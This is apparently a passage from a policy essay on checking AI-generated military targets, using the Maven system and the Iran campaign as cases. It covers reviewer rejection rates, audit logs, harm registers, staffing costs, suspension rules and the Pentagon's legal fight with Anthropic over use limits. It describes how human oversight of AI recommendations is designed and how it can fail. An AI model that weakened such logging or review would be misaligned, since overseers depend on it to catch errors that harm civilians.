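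The best evidence that reviewers were able to reject recommendations is that they rejected some. If, for example, 2% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those, they should reject about 7 of every 500, and the chance that they would reject none is less than one in 1,000. A record with no rejections therefore suggests that reviewers weren't looking or didn't feel free to object, unless staff had already removed the bad targets. Whoever assesses the review should count those earlier removals too, and check whether superiors overruled the people who objected.

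If the file doesn't name a reviewer, whoever is assessing the review should assume that no independent review took place until the command produces someone who remembers doing it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI recommendations. This would cost almost nothing, but it would create a scapegoat unless that person had the time, evidence and authority to reject a recommendation.

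### What did the system show, and what did it log?

A useful log would preserve the screen as the reviewer saw it, including the rank, any score and any warning. It would also record the model version, the connected databases, the settings, and who or what first proposed the target.

The Pentagon already requires similar records when teams use AI to write or test software. Under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, these teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve changes to functions that affect safety. No public rule sets equivalent requirements for AI-generated targets.

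Without a log, the judge can neither blame nor clear the software, and should reject any confident official statement that does either. If the log is missing an entry for one target but has entries for all the others around it, the judge has reason to question the people who could delete entries.

### Who would receive a report of harm?

Each command should be able to name an office that receives reports of civilian harm and produce a register showing when each report arrived, who assessed it and what they decided. An inspector can test the system by choosing ten reports that Airwars has published and asking the command for the status of each. If the command can't find them, its official casualty count has very little value as evidence of civilian harm.

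A missing register also counts against the command's later reviews, even if the strikes happened to hit the right buildings, because an old label that misled one team may still be in the database when the next team uses it.

### What delay costs

The military's main objection is that careful review takes time, and delay can lose targets and get people killed. Directive 3000.09 reflects this view. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives, and rules out the idea that never attacking is safest. Hegseth applied the same reasoning to anti-drone weapons on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

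Whether extra checking justifies the delay depends on the target. Suppose that 2% of recommendations are wrong and that an extra hour of checking catches half of them, preventing one wrong strike for every 100 targets. If the targets are mobile launchers and 40 of the 100 drive away in that hour, few commanders would accept the delay, since those launchers may fire on their troops. The delay would do almost no harm if the targets were old barracks.

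Wrong strikes also hurt the force that carries them out. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. In special operations missions, the success rate rose as the rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could have improved both, so this doesn't prove that care causes success, but it is evidence against the belief that protecting civilians must make a force less effective.

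Target review would benefit from the rule in Hegseth's memo that every approval step must have a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for escalating disputes. This would help prevent waits like the 45 days that planners described in Syria. But the memo requires a signed explanation only for refusals, and target review should require one for approvals too.

### Which remedies are worth their cost

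Of the remedies, audit logs offer the most benefit for the resources they need. At 10 megabytes per target, a record of all 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war would take about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Logs don't stop a wrong strike by themselves, but without them nobody can tell whether the other remedies are working. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep a readable trace of their reasoning. The trace is worth having as a clue, though it may not match what produced the model's answer.

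Minimum staffing would cost more, but not much by military standards. At 400 targets a day and 30 minutes each, a command needs 17 reviewers on 12-hour shifts, or about 30 people once it allows for days off. At $200,000 per person, that is $6 million a year, about the price of three Tomahawk missiles. A limit on how many planned targets a command may approve for each qualified reviewer on duty would work better than a minimum headcount, which a command could easily meet with people who have no access to recent images. Under such a limit, a command that cut its reviewers would also have to approve targets more slowly, except when troops were under attack.

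Rosen and Anderson-Samways go further, proposing that people carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the cycle. Four half-hour reviews of 400 targets would take 67 people a day, and the later reviews would add little if every reviewer read the same file.

If agencies had to vet every target, they would have less time for the riskiest ones, which is the problem the Joint Chiefs identified. A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. It could require agencies to vet any fixed site that nobody has confirmed within a year, and any building of a type civilians normally use. This vetting has to happen in peacetime, because updating even the critical North Korean targets took more than a year.

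Independent testing costs more than keeping logs but far less than the weapons that depend on it. Congress has already ordered a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and the White House memorandum called for standard testing methods within 120 days. Those methods will be most useful if they test the people together with the software, because an accuracy test of the recognition models alone would never find the kind of error that destroyed the school in Minab. Testers could plant 20 false entries in the target list for an exercise and count how many reach final approval.

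Suspending a system after grave harm is the hardest remedy to design. Foreign Policy In Focus proposes that credible evidence of such harm should trigger a pause in the system's use in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation of the system's role. This would give commanders a strong reason to find the cause quickly. But Maven also displays no-strike zones and the positions of friendly forces, so switching it off during a war could make another mistake more likely. Commanders might also avoid acknowledging harm to keep the system.

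It would usually be safer to suspend attacks on the type of target that shares the error, such as fixed sites with equally old records, and to keep using Maven for launchers that somebody can see. An official outside the targeting chain should decide when the pause starts and ends. If an investigation finds that the software itself caused the error, the software should be suspended.

Crootof also proposes compensating civilians harmed in wartime accidents without requiring proof of a crime. The Pentagon would regularly have to pay for its mistakes, which would give it a reason to record them, though the payments would not prevent any particular strike.

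### Whether a vendor's terms can serve as a check

Companies can also try to limit how the military uses their products. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", and in March 2026 Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

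A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make operations fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In August, a judge in California had struck down a parallel designation made under a different law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full Washington court.

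Whoever wins, the dispute suggests that a vendor's terms are a weak check on targeting. Anthropic's two limits did not cover recommendations that a person approves, and the military used Claude in the Iran campaign during the dispute. A customer as large as the Pentagon can also find another supplier. The June memorandum directs agencies to make sure no company can disable or materially change a system without the government's approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

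The Pentagon has a fair point that a private company should not be able to stop a military system mid-operation. Elected officials are better placed than a supplier to decide how a country fights. Crootof strongly criticises the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic but agrees that the public shouldn't rely on companies for this protection, since contractors usually have a strong incentive to praise their products.

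A vendor can still state in writing, before delivery, which tasks its product cannot do reliably. If a command then uses the product for one of those tasks, an inspector will have a dated warning and can ask who read it.
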